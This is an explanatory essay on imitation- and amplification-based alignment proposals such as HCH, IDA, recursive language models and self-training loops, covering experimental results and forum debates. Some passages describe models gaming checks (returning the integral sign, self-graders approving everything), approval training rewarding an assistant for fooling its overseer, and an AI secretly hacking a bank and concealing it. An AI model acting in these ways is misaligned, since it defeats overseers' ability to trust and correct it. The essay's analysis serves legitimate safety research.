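Researchers have tried to imitate a learning process directly, though with computer programs as the learners instead of people. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, first ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning program on many separate tasks. They saved everything it saw, did and received as a reward, from its early failures to its eventual success. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from a long stretch of what came before, by minimising

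−Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here aₜ is the learner's action at step t, oₜ is what it observes at that step, and hₜ₋₁ is the history before that step. The stretches cover several attempts at the task, and the learner gets better from one attempt to the next, so the model has to predict this improvement to predict the learner's actions well. The researchers then froze the model's weights and gave it new tasks.

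The model improved with practice on the new tasks, and needed less experience than the program it had imitated. For comparison, the researchers trained another model only on records of experts. That model did poorly in one experiment, where the player has to find out which of ten levers pays best.

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* argues that these results show much less than they seem to. In a task called Dark Room, the agent has to find a hidden goal in a 9 by 9 grid. It has 20 steps per attempt, and the goal stays in the same place between attempts. The agent can therefore wander until it receives a reward, then return to the same square on later attempts. If it remembered which squares it had tried, it could cover the 80 squares around its starting point in as few as four attempts. The post's author would have seen strong evidence of a general learning method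 if a model trained in Dark Room could then learn something quite different, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes.

The lever experiment is stronger evidence that a model can imitate learning. The rewards were under odd-numbered levers 95% of the time in training and under even-numbered levers 95% of the time in the test. The imitating model adapted to this reversal better than a model trained by reinforcement learning, so it hadn't just memorised which levers were good. It seems to have copied at least part of its teacher's learning rule. But that rule is very short. The teacher tracks each lever's average reward and adds a bonus for levers it has seldom tried.

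None of this tests whether the model could go further than its teacher. Laskin and colleagues' procedure trains each teacher until it has mastered its task, so the records already include excellent play. Byrnes compares this to watching a friend take an hour and 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game, then beating the same opponent in five minutes. The person watching has learned how to beat that opponent, but not necessarily how to learn. To tell the two apart, he suggests ending the records well before the teacher has finished improving and seeing whether the model keeps getting better. A commenter offered a later paper as an example of a model outdoing its teacher, but after going through the graphs with Byrnes, he conceded that he had misread the main one.

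Later research has dealt mostly with memory. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) added a second network that compresses old experience into a fixed-size store. When the recent history fills up, this network combines it with the old store to make a new one. The model therefore updates a state as it goes, as a unit with memory does.

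The researchers tested this by interrupting the lever game. The teacher pulled levers 50 times, made 50 meaningless, unrewarded moves, and then pulled the same set of levers 50 more times. A model of the original kind with a short context forgot the first half and had to explore again. A model of that kind with a context long enough to hold the whole game handled the 50-move interruption, but did much worse when the interruption was lengthened to 100 or 200 moves. The model with the compressed store did about as well as the teacher at both longer lengths, though it had trained only on interruptions of 50 moves.

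So a model can learn what to keep in memory, and this can carry over to gaps longer than any it has seen. But the model still only matches its teacher. Ma and colleagues say that the weak teaching program limits both their model and the original kind in a harder version of Dark Room, where the agent must find a hidden key before a hidden door. Two other methods did better, but they needed information such as the best possible actions.

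The mathematics suggests why. Ma and colleagues show that a perfectly trained model would follow

π(a | x) = Σ P(M | x) P(a | x, M)

where x is the history so far and the sum is over the possible tasks M. The model estimates which task it is facing, then acts as its teacher would act at the same point in that task. This is useful if Hugh is the teacher, because the model would respond to a new subject as Hugh would. But the result holds only for histories that the teacher could have produced. If the records stop when Hugh is still a beginner, training does nothing to determine what the model should do as an expert.

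The method can also require records from thousands of separate learners, according to *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024). A computer can produce that many learners in a simple game, but the human equivalent would be detailed records of thousands of people each mastering a subject. The paper also reports that the ability to learn from context is unstable and can fade as training continues.

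### How errors grow over a long episode

Longer episodes also give an imitator more time to go wrong. A classic result about imitation says that the harm can grow with the square of the episode's length. Suppose the imitator has a chance ε of making a mistake at each step, as long as it stays in situations like those in its training data. After a mistake it may be in a situation Hugh was never in, where it has nothing to copy, so in the worst case every later step goes wrong too, as with a bad input that a unit never forgets. A mistake at step t of an episode of T steps then spoils T − t + 1 steps, and the expected number of bad steps is at most

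ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

If the episode is ten times longer, this limit is about 100 times larger, because the imitator makes about ten times as many first mistakes and each has about ten times as long to do damage.

The worst case is quite realistic for a learner. If Hugh's imitator misunderstands what a matrix is in the first week, it may misread every later chapter. But if it can notice the misunderstanding and get back on course, the harm grows only in proportion to the length. With a chance of error of 0.01% per step, the expected numbers of bad steps are roughly:

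| Steps in the episode | If the imitator never recovers | If each mistake spoils ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 3,679 | 10 |

Developers can teach an imitator to recover by letting it work, asking Hugh what he would do in the situations it gets into, and adding his answers to its training data. This is easy when an episode lasts an hour. But if the imitator has spent a simulated year learning a subject its own way, Hugh has to understand what it has learned before he can say what he would do in its place.

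Newer theory shows that length isn't always a problem. It considers whole episodes instead of separate steps. In the simplest case, Hugh always does the same thing given the same history, and his complete rule, including how he learns, is one of N candidates that the model could adopt. Consider a wrong candidate that departs from Hugh somewhere in more than 1% of episodes. It matches n recorded episodes with a probability of less than 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that any such candidate survives is less than

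N × 0.99ⁿ

This formula doesn't depend on the length of the episode. If N is 2¹⁰⁰, the size of the searches Byrnes mentioned, 7,400 recorded episodes are enough that the model will almost certainly agree with Hugh from beginning to end in at least 99% of episodes. If the worst possible episode does a fixed amount of harm, the expected harm doesn't grow with length either.

The number of episodes needed does not depend on their length, and 7,400 episodes of one year each would take one person 7,400 years. The developers could record many people for a year each, but the model would then have to learn how those people differ as well as how each one learns. Real people also behave partly at random, which usually raises the number of episodes needed even further.

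The calculation also assumes that Hugh's rule is among the candidates, and Byrnes denies this for a transformer with frozen weights. If no candidate learns as Hugh does, adding records will only help select the one that comes closest over the recorded period. Even if the right rule is included, the guarantee covers only episodes of the recorded length. Two candidates can match Hugh's behavior throughout a year of study but predict different behavior in the second year, and no number of one-year records will show which is right.

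## What do language models show about starting from a weak unit?

Language models have learned to predict text written by millions of people. Such a model can read a question in ordinary words, suggest subquestions and combine the answers without having seen Hugh do so. This is useful because nobody has detailed records of thousands of people each mastering a subject, or even of one person dividing a million questions. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues had to write H by hand. A developer today can give the job to a language model with a page of instructions, which makes it the natural candidate for the base unit.

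A language model imitates many kinds of writers rather than one person, because to predict text well it has to continue a lawyer's letter, a teenager's post and a physics paper, each in its own style. In a comment on harsimony's post *Bootstrapping Language Models* (2022), gwern describes a model as countless sub-models, ranked by how well each seems to fit the task. gwern uses this description to explain an OpenAI experiment in which a small version of GPT-3 became much better at translating into French after training on a large version's translations, even though those translations contained very little information about French. According to gwern, the small model could already translate but couldn't reliably identify the task from the text, and the training moved the right sub-model to the top of the ranking.

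HCH starts from a person whom the developers choose, whereas a tree of language models starts from a blend of writers that nobody chose. Rewording a question may lead the model to imitate different writers, so developers learn less about the other copies by checking one. Companies then train most language models to follow instructions, and many to earn rewards for correct answers. After that training, a model's output is no longer a prediction of what any person would write, so Cohen and Hutter's argument about the safety of imitators doesn't cover these models.

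### How long can one unit work?

METR, which tests AI systems, publishes a measure roughly comparable to Hugh's one-day episode. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it said the figures it published in June for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were not robust.

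By this measure, a single unit can already handle tasks longer than Hugh's day, but the measure counts tasks of a length that the unit completes only half the time. If one unit consults ten others, and the answer is right only when all eleven succeed, a 50% success rate for each gives a right answer about once in 2,000 tries. To use such units in a tree, developers would have to give each one much shorter tasks that it almost always completes. A long horizon also doesn't mean that the model learns as it works.

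A model can also read only a limited amount at once, which for GPT-5 is 272,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave GPT-5 questions about sets of 1,000 documents, totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. GPT-5 scored zero on its own. The researchers then stored the text as a variable in a programming session. GPT-5 saw only the text's length, a short extract and instructions for reaching the rest, and wrote code to search the text and open parts of it. The variable works like a pointer in strong HCH. With only this external store added, GPT-5 answered 88% of the questions.

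The store can help even when the text fits in the model's context window. Another task used only about 32,000 tokens but required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone and 43.9 with the store, because its code could go through the pairs systematically.

### What do calls to copies add?

In the full design, the model's code can also send pieces of the text to fresh copies, which return only their answers. With more levels, those copies get their own store and can call further copies. This is amplification without distillation. The model plays H, helped by worked examples in its instructions, and it gets no feedback on whether an answer is correct.

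Zhang and colleagues tried up to three levels with two models: GPT-5, which called the cheaper GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The scores out of 100 were:

| Task | Model | Alone | Store only | One level of copies | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find facts spread over several of 1,000 documents | GPT-5 | 0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
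| | Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Label nearly every entry and combine the labels | GPT-5 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Compare nearly every pair of entries | GPT-5 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

The comparison task has only 20 questions and the labelling task 50, so a difference of a few points means little. Still, GPT-5's score on the comparison task rises with every extra level, while a second level cuts Qwen3-Coder's labelling score from 48 to 26. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder makes more of them than GPT-5 in the programs it writes, and in a deeper tree its copies make them too. A unit that works in a shallow tree can therefore make too many errors to work in a deep one.

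Qwen3-Coder also had trouble telling which questions to divide, which is the first job on H's list. It tried to call a copy for everything and made thousands of calls on basic tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions.

A model can do worse by dividing a problem badly than by not dividing it. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% with a store and one level of copies. But its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When the researchers added hints on how to divide the problems, those scores rose to 32.0% and 46.0%, and the overall score to 65.6%. By writing the hints, the researchers did part of H's work. *D-CORE* (2026) trains a model on its own divisions of tasks that require software tools, without a stronger model as teacher, but showing the model reference solutions mattered most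 for getting good divisions.

A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, struggled with the store because it couldn't program well enough. Zhang and colleagues improved its scores by a median of 28% by training it on about 1,000 records of the 480-billion-parameter model doing the task. They trained it only to manage the store and the calls, because answering a subquestion is much like answering any other question. H′ and X divide the work in the same way. The small model became a better H′ by copying a stronger model, and it is unclear whether it could have improved by itself.

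### Why might forgetful copies do better?

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study an even simpler unit, which can only call a copy of itself and return an answer. They prove that a deep enough tree of copies, each able to read a text of length S, can solve any problem solvable in time exponential in S. A single model that keeps summarising its own notes can solve only problems that need memory proportional to S. The first result closely resembles the one for weak HCH. The second suggests that a relay of workers, each passing one page of notes to the next, is weaker in principle than a tree of workers who each see just as little. But the tree may need exponentially many levels, and the proof assumes that every copy follows its rule perfectly.

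They also trained a model with three billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, to solve logic puzzles by recursion. The model must decide whether the variables in a puzzle can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. It fixes one variable and passes the simplified puzzle to a fresh copy of itself. If the copy finds no solution, the model tries the other value. A standard search algorithm takes the place of H, and the model learns from records of the algorithm's correct searches. The trained model scored 98% on easy puzzles, 95% on medium ones and 64% on puzzles harder than those it had trained on. Guessing would score 50%, and four larger models without this training scored between 46% and 53% on the hard puzzles.

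A second experiment used Go on a 4×4 board and a network of only 3.2 million parameters. On searches longer than any in training, the recursive version reproduced the whole search 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a version that wrote everything in one sequence and 5.6% for one that erased finished work and kept summaries. On search lengths seen in training, the single-sequence version identified the correct winner about 97% of the time but gave a valid proof only 81.6% of the time. IDA's distillation step copies final answers, and checking only those would not have revealed this gap.

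Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* why it can help for each copy of a model to see only its own subproblem. Suppose the result of some inner step happens to equal the final answer in every training example. A model that sees the whole record can learn to copy that number instead of working out the answer, which fails as soon as the two numbers differ. A copy that sees only its own subproblem can't learn this shortcut. With enough data, a model that sees everything does as well as the isolated copies on familiar problems, but it fails on records only modestly longer than those in training. The copies of Hugh who each see one page of the contract miss its definition of "sale", but they also can't be misled by irrelevant patterns on the other pages.

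### Training a model on its own amplified work

Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, add training. They started with Llama 3.2, a three-billion-parameter model, and collected 110 integrals that the larger GPT-4o could solve and Llama couldn't. They set aside ten for training and had a model generate about 500 variants of each, most of them meant to be easier. They then trained Llama on the variants by reinforcement learning, and its accuracy on the other 100 integrals rose from 1% to 82%. When they trained it on the ten originals alone, its accuracy never passed 3% and fell to zero within 30 steps.

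The model didn't judge difficulty well. One of the paper's own examples begins with

(x² + 1) / (x⁴ + 2x² + 1)

and offers x² / (x⁴ + 1) as an easier version, then 1 / (x² + 1) as an easier version still. But the bottom of the original fraction is (x² + 1)², so the original already equals 1 / (x² + 1). The first "easier" version is harder than the original, and the second is the same problem. Simonds and Yoshiyama report that about 8% of the variants were effectively unsolvable and that many more were harder than the problems they came from.

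These mistakes did little harm because a program checked every solution, comparing it numerically with the integral around five random points, so an unsolvable variant earned no reward. IDA must work without such a program. The method also never combines the answers to the variants into an answer to the original problem, a step that IDA needs. Early versions of the model learned to pass the check by returning the integral sign itself, until the researchers blocked this. High scores under such a check are not evidence that a model's good intentions would survive amplification.

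Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, come closer to IDA. They trained small networks of 14.2 million parameters on easy problems, then had them label harder ones by combining their own answers to the parts. Each network trained on those labels and repeated the process. No program checked the answers. A fixed rule took the place of H, and the researchers supplied the division of problems into parts.

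In one task, the network had to find a route through a grid of rooms. It started with single rooms and added one room per round, joining its routes through the corridors between them, until it reached 13 rooms. In another task, it started by adding numbers of up to seven digits and worked up to 23 digits. When networks labelled the harder problems without first dividing them into smaller ones, they gained little or nothing on either task.

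The joining rule gives wrong answers to addition problems that need a carry between blocks. To add 1160 and 2245, it adds 11 and 22 to get 33, adds 60 and 45 to get 105, and writes the results side by side as 33105 instead of the correct 3405. With such labels in the training data, performance improved at first and then got worse. Leaving out every sum with a carry between blocks fixed this, and the network could still solve such sums, probably because it had seen carries elsewhere.

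Leaving out bad labels didn't work for a task that asks for the longest run of one symbol in a string. The halves 01111 and 11200 contain runs of four and two ones, which join into a run of six, but the rule for combining answers keeps the longer run and answers four. No label could therefore exceed the longest run within a part, and accuracy on runs three symbols longer was close to zero. Overall accuracy stayed high, which hid this failure. This resembles one of Christiano's obstructions, because more rounds of the same procedure don't help.

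### Is there a starting threshold?

Shin and colleagues repeated the grid task with weaker starting networks. A network that solved 99.4% of single rooms before training solved an average of 80.9% of grids of 2 to 13 rooms afterward. One that began at 79.9% ended at 19.4%. If mistakes in different rooms are independent, using the starting network on each room separately and joining the answers would solve about 96% of those grids with the stronger network and 25% with the weaker one. Training therefore probably didn't make either network more accurate than this method. It let the network solve a grid in one call instead of up to thirteen, which is the purpose of distillation, but somewhat less accurately.

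*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a similar effect in models that add numbers. Ten models trained on numbers of up to ten digits, then generated their own training data of 11-digit sums. For models with less than 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums, more of this data made the results worse. At 98% accuracy, a million generated sums would include 20,000 wrong ones.

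Language models can start from a much lower level. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) used puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Models from Google's Gemma 3 family generated several answers to each puzzle, checked each answer repeatedly, and accepted or rejected it by a vote of those checks. They were then trained to prefer the answers they had accepted. Accuracy rose from 7.8% to 8.4% for the model with one billion parameters, and from 31.0% to 40.7% for the one with four billion. Qi and colleagues conclude that a model needs about 30% accuracy before its judgments help more than they harm. But these two models started at about 8% and 31%, so the threshold could be anywhere between those figures.

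*UCoder* (2025), by contrast, reports larger gains for a smaller model. Over six rounds of self-training on programming, a model with seven billion parameters gained 6.1 to 13.2 percentage points, depending on the test, while one with 32 billion gained 3.0 to 4.9. The paper attributes this to smaller models having more knowledge that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out. The result is limited evidence about weak starting units, because seven billion parameters isn't especially small and the system chose among programs by running them, which gave it information from outside the model.

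So the level a unit needs depends on the signal. Llama could start at 1% because a program rejected its mistakes and some of the variants were easy enough for it to solve. Even then, a model may need some training before it can learn from easier problems. Simonds and Yoshiyama took a seven-billion-parameter model already trained on variants and let it practise on variants of the exam questions it had failed. It then solved three or four more out of 20. Without the earlier training, the same model solved none of those questions.

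A group's vote can also be a better training signal than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a model answers a problem 20 times, is always wrong, and gives its most common answer three times. The vote wrongly rewards those three answers but correctly rejects the other 17, so 85% of the rewards are right. In one case described in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) finds that such votes can replace an outside check when the remaining mistakes are rare and differ from problem to problem. Votes are likely to fail where a misconception is widespread, as with Hugh's fixed misconceptions in the tree.

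Each of these figures marks where one training method starts to work on one kind of problem, not Christiano's universality threshold. A unit above them may still be unable to carry out some kinds of reasoning.

### Why do the gains stop?

With the best setting in each round, Qi and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model scored 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1% after one, two and three rounds of self-training. The gain from the second round to the third is within the variation between runs. When one round of self-training was followed by one round of training on correct answers, the score rose to 53.2%. The gap was smaller with a better judge, as the 12-billion-parameter version reached 52.8% by criticising and revising its own answers, compared with 53.6% when it trained on correct ones.

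*SeRL* (2025) describes training on majority votes as a way to make a single sample as accurate as a vote among many. Once it is that accurate, another vote adds nothing, so the gain from amplification no longer outweighs the loss from distillation. gwern also thinks this trick works only once, because it brings out the best sub-model, and repeating it won't help if that sub-model isn't good enough.

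gwern's test for any such loop is to ask where new information comes from. A Go program can keep learning from itself because computation can work out the consequences of the rules. No amount of thought will reveal the gender of a French noun to a model that never saw it, just as no tree can recover the random function in Christiano's brain. Dividing questions can add something when the parts determine the whole, as in a grid of rooms.

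### When does the loop make a model worse?

Some self-training loops improve a model at first and then make it worse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), training on majority votes initially worked about as well as training on correct answers, and at its best roughly doubled the starting model's performance on new mathematics problems. Longer training could destroy the gains. *Checking the Checkers* describes research in which every reward that a model generated for itself eventually led to collapse, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In another case, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward kept rising.

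The reward can rise because a vote measures agreement, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time receives the full reward. It is in the same position as a model that always returns cousin_it's "universal answer".

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that when one network both writes and grades answers, it can raise its reward either by writing better answers or by grading more generously. It may end up approving almost everything. The reverse happened in one system that *CoVerRL* (2026) tested, where the model lost the ability to recognise correct answers and its accuracy after checking and revising its work fell from about 45% to nearly zero. Balancing the examples of correct and incorrect answers in its training prevented this.

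A little outside information helps a great deal. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one model scored an average of 35.40 over nine tests when Lean had to verify a proof of each majority answer, compared with 35.56 with correct answers. In another study, obtaining correct answers for a fifth of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers targeted particular problems, but not if they chose at random. In IDA, this information would have to come from a person in H's role who reads some of the divisions and subanswers in every round. If H′ has fully replaced that person, and H′ is a language model with the same blind spots as X, the loop gets no more outside information than the ones that collapsed.

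## How do the proposals differ in the unit they require?

A proposal that relies on imitated humans must specify who the human is, how long that person works, what they remember, how many copies there are, and where any ability beyond the person's own comes from. The table compares nine designs on these points. Two of them, indirect normativity and the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), define an AI's goal as whatever a certain person would write down after a long deliberation. The AI has to work out what that would be, and neither design involves training an imitator.

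| Proposal | Who or what it imitates | For how long | With what memory | In how many copies | Where extra ability comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak HCH | One person, perfectly | One episode, such as a day | None between questions | An unlimited tree | Dividing questions |
| Strong HCH | One person, perfectly | One episode | A shared external store and follow-up messages | An unlimited tree | Dividing questions and sharing notes |
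| Imitation-based IDA | A person working with the current assistant | One episode | Usually none between episodes | One trained assistant, which answers many calls | Calls to the assistant, distilled after each round |
| Approval-based IDA | No one; a person scores the assistant's answers | Long enough to judge one answer | Usually none between answers | One judge, with many calls to assistants | A search for answers that the judge approves of |
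| Low-bandwidth oversight | A person who sees one short message | Long enough to handle that message | Only pointers to an external store | A very large number | Combining tiny steps, and using outside information |
| Indirect normativity | One person, defined mathematically | As long as the person wants | Everything the person remembers | One, who may create more | Vast time and computing power |
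| QACI | One person in real surroundings | One fixed interval | Only what the question contains | One per interval, in a chain of any length | Passing answers on to further intervals |
| Wyeth's ARAD | A person working with a slightly smarter advisor | Not fixed | Ordinary human memory | One person and one advisor per round | The advice, distilled after each round |
| Wyeth's imitation of one person | One person's actions, including how they learn | Months or years | Everything the person remembers and learns | One, or more if needed | Running faster and building software tools |

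### Judging answers instead of writing them

In imitation-based IDA, H writes answers for the assistant to copy. In approval-based IDA, the assistant proposes an answer, H scores it with help from earlier assistants, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. If S(x, a) is the score that H's team gives to answer a on question x, a perfectly trained assistant would return

argmaxₐ S(x, a)

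which means the answer with the highest score.

In a comment on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Christiano called this his preferred approach to distillation. He added that the judge has to be a team of a human and AIs, because a human alone wouldn't understand what the assistant was doing at all. The team scores each action when the assistant proposes it, without waiting for the results. Christiano says this loses nothing, even for actions that pay off only much later, as long as the assistant is supposed to be weaker than the team, because the assistant can rely on the team's view of the long-term effects.

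If the assistant is trained on H's approval, H doesn't have to be able to write a good answer. Someone who could never have found a proof may still be able to check it. If people recognise good ideas more easily than they produce them, as Hubinger notes, approval should make training more efficient, and the assistant may come up with ideas that no human would have had. Approval also deals with the case of the robot that can stack blocks only slowly, because a person scoring its attempts would score a slow success above a failure.

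In exchange, H's judgment has to withstand a search for its weaknesses. Suppose that one possible answer in 10,000 is wrong but so persuasive that Hugh would give it full marks. An imitator would give such an answer only as often as Hugh himself would write it. But if training tries 100,000 answers at random and reinforces the one with the highest score, the chance that it comes across at least one of the persuasive wrong answers is

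1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

Random scoring mistakes do little harm to a reinforcement learner, but mistakes that always favour the same bad answers will teach it to give those answers.

Hubinger points out that developers will notice the problem quickly if the bad ideas fail as soon as someone tests them. If the ideas take years to fail, approval will look better than it is. Training for approval also rewards the assistant for fooling H, so it may learn to hide facts or to make its workings harder to inspect.

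Approval-based IDA doesn't generally lead to HCH either. Its limit is a tree in which a model maximises the approval of a human, who consults an older model, which maximises the approval of another human, and so on. An argument that a tree of careful people would be safe doesn't apply here, because this tree also contains models whose behaviour nobody has specified. Hubinger mentions one way to get back to HCH: H scores each answer by how close it is to what H would have said before seeing it. This again requires H to be able to write good answers, and H may find it hard to ignore an answer after reading it.

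The two versions can also become alike if H uses the assistants carelessly. A person in HCH could tell his copies to go through millions of possible answers and return the one he would rate highest. A model that imitates this person perfectly would also be searching for the answer he would rate highest. The AI safety researcher William Saunders therefore wanted to use imitation wherever people can divide a problem without such a search, and approval only where they can't. He worried that many problems would require approval, including finding better ways to divide questions than people already use. For those cases he suggested restricting what the assistant may say, for instance to phrases from a fixed library, or having a sceptical judge reject anything the judge doesn't understand.

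### Security amplification

Christiano hoped to make H harder to fool through security amplification, which means building a group that is more secure than its members. It addresses attacks, which are inputs that make every copy of a person misbehave, so voting among the copies can't stop them.

If questions too simple to divide are also too simple to contain an attack, the group can break any input into harmless pieces. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on one person. Developers can repeat the process with groups in place of individuals, and Christiano hoped that the simplest attack would eventually become too complex for anyone to find.

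The gain could grow quickly because complexity is measured on a logarithmic scale. If each round added ten bits to the complexity of the simplest attack, a random search would have to try 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many inputs after one round and about 10³⁰ times as many after ten. The ten bits are only an illustration, as nobody has measured how much a round would add.

Nguyen gives the example of an AI with internet access that has to explain why the Roman Empire was successful. Reading everything relevant might corrupt any single copy, so the copy at the top is told only the question and that the internet exists. Copies at the bottom look up small facts, and those in between combine a few short answers at a time. The material must be split up by something too simple to corrupt, such as a program that passes on ten words at a time.

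Christiano tested the idea on imaginary weaknesses. In one, a person fails badly whenever he sees or even thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". If some copies each see one word and others work with pointers to those words, the group may understand a sentence containing the phrase although no copy has read it. An attacker then has to create a situation in which the group itself is likely to produce the phrase. The copies can make this harder by choosing some of their wording at random. Christiano thought nothing could be done if the fatal phrase were as common as "one more", so the person has to be fairly secure to begin with.

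An argument that is more persuasive than it should be is harder to defend against, because somebody has to judge it. Copies could check it in pieces, asking whether conclusion x follows from premises a and b without reading all three in full. They could then review the record of these checks and ask whether it should have convinced them. But a false argument might pass these checks at every level, so that the record is convincing, the record of checking the record is convincing, and so on. More rounds would never make such an argument harder to find, so it would be an obstruction. Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument with this property should count as an attack.

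The group can go wrong even if no copy ever meets an attack. One commenter pointed out that a system of simple parts can often run any program, so an attacker might hide a program in the input and get the group to run it. Computer hackers do something similar when they make existing software misbehave by running harmless fragments of it in a new order. The way copies phrase their questions also matters. According to Christiano, a copy that has an estimate V of the user's values should ask, "Given that V is my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" rather than "What behaviour is best according to V?" That wording leaves room to consult the user. Saunders and Wei Dai both misread Christiano's first explanation of this point, and Wei Dai guessed that more than 80% of readers had too, so the people in H's role would probably need a lot of training.

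Security amplification also removes only the weaknesses that come from the human, and training may add new ones. Christiano proposed security amplification in 2016, with meta-execution as its method for dividing inputs. He later added a note that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution couldn't work on its own. Some years later, a reader searched the forum and found only one passing mention of either idea in the previous three years.

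### A person who sees only short messages

Saunders found two different versions of H in Christiano's writing and named them the high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers. A high-bandwidth overseer is a helpful person who has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much of the material as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only inputs from a limited set, and must pass on everything else without reading it. Security amplification needs a low-bandwidth overseer because an attack has to fit within the input a copy can see.

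Saunders worked out how much a copy could see if the number of possible inputs lay between 10⁸, which Christiano considered fairly safe, and 10³⁰, which he didn't:

- between 5 and 20 lowercase letters in any order
- between 2 and 7 words from a vocabulary of 10,000
- between 6 and 24 pixels of a picture with 16 shades of grey

Ordinary English is so predictable that the same range allows about 10 to 38 words of typical text.

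With so few possible inputs, a fixed list of replies could replace the person. Saunders argued that anyone who doubts that a very large number of calls to such a list could do some task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could do it. He concluded that humans would first have to work out how to reason in explicit steps, and that an AI trained this way would learn those steps rather than really learning to reason from humans.

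This moves much of the difficulty to before training begins. If a high-bandwidth H faces a hard decision, assistants can prepare a summary and leave the rest to H's good sense. A low-bandwidth H needs a method that somebody has already divided into tiny steps, and the method must cover philosophical questions, such as what makes one decision theory better than another. Saunders said understanding this made him more nervous about whether Christiano's approach would work.

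Christiano had some evidence that small steps can do more than one might expect. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what is in a picture. One debater might say the picture shows a cat because the animal has pointy ears. If the other disagrees, the first says that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background, and the argument continues in this way until it reaches a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thought an honest debater could win quite easily. If so, copies who each see only a pixel or a short message could follow the same steps in reverse and recognise the cat.

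A commenter replied that this works only when people can say what the difference is. Most people can tell apart photographs of two friends who look alike but can't describe the features they use, so an honest debater would have nothing to point to. The translator in Wei Dai's example also relies on tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't state.

### Does the small unit still know how to be helpful?

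Losing the ability to translate may be acceptable, because the system can consult a translator. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai argued that a low-bandwidth overseer would also lose much of what makes a person helpful. To follow a request well, people draw on their knowledge of human beings, infer what the user wants, and weigh the request against the user's other concerns. They can't explain most of this. A copy who sees only a few words at a time can't use it, and would take language too literally. It wouldn't notice the problem, because a sentence often seems ambiguous only to someone who understands the language well.

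In Wei Dai's example, he asks his AI to make him some money, and it secretly hacks into his bank, not knowing that he would object. Christiano answered that this would show a lack of competence, not bad intentions. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the break-in because it knew that Dai would otherwise correct it. Christiano thought a competent system could probably avoid such an obvious mistake, and that the mistake wouldn't stop people from correcting the system afterwards.

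Wei Dai thought the system would run into the same problem again if it tried to learn what it lacks from books, recordings and conversations with people. If it learns from people in large pieces, it may corrupt them and then learn from their corrupted answers, but if it learns in small pieces, it misses the tacit knowledge it needs.

Saunders suggested that AI researchers could spend a long time preparing instructions for the copies, so that no copy would have to spot an ambiguity unaided in 15 minutes. Wei Dai couldn't imagine sufficient instructions that didn't amount to "execute this hand-coded algorithm". If the copies were only executing an algorithm, they would be what he called "human transistors", and developers could program the steps into a computer instead.

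Christiano gave two reasons for using IDA anyway. First, people might be able to write a program that works but is far too slow to run, and IDA could train a fast approximation of it. Second, a person who sees only small inputs can still express much more than a hand-written rule. He considered the first reason more important, but it isn't a reason to imitate a human, because the slow program can take H's place from the start.

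Wei Dai later added a note that he had used "corrigibility" in a different sense from Christiano. Christiano still called the post a reasonable but not decisive objection. He hoped to find a unit that doesn't pursue harmful goals as it grows and that understands the user better with each round, but he wasn't optimistic about finding one that already understood the user very well. They therefore agreed that the small unit would begin with a poor understanding of people, but disagreed about whether amplification could make up for it.

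### Two designs built on one long deliberation

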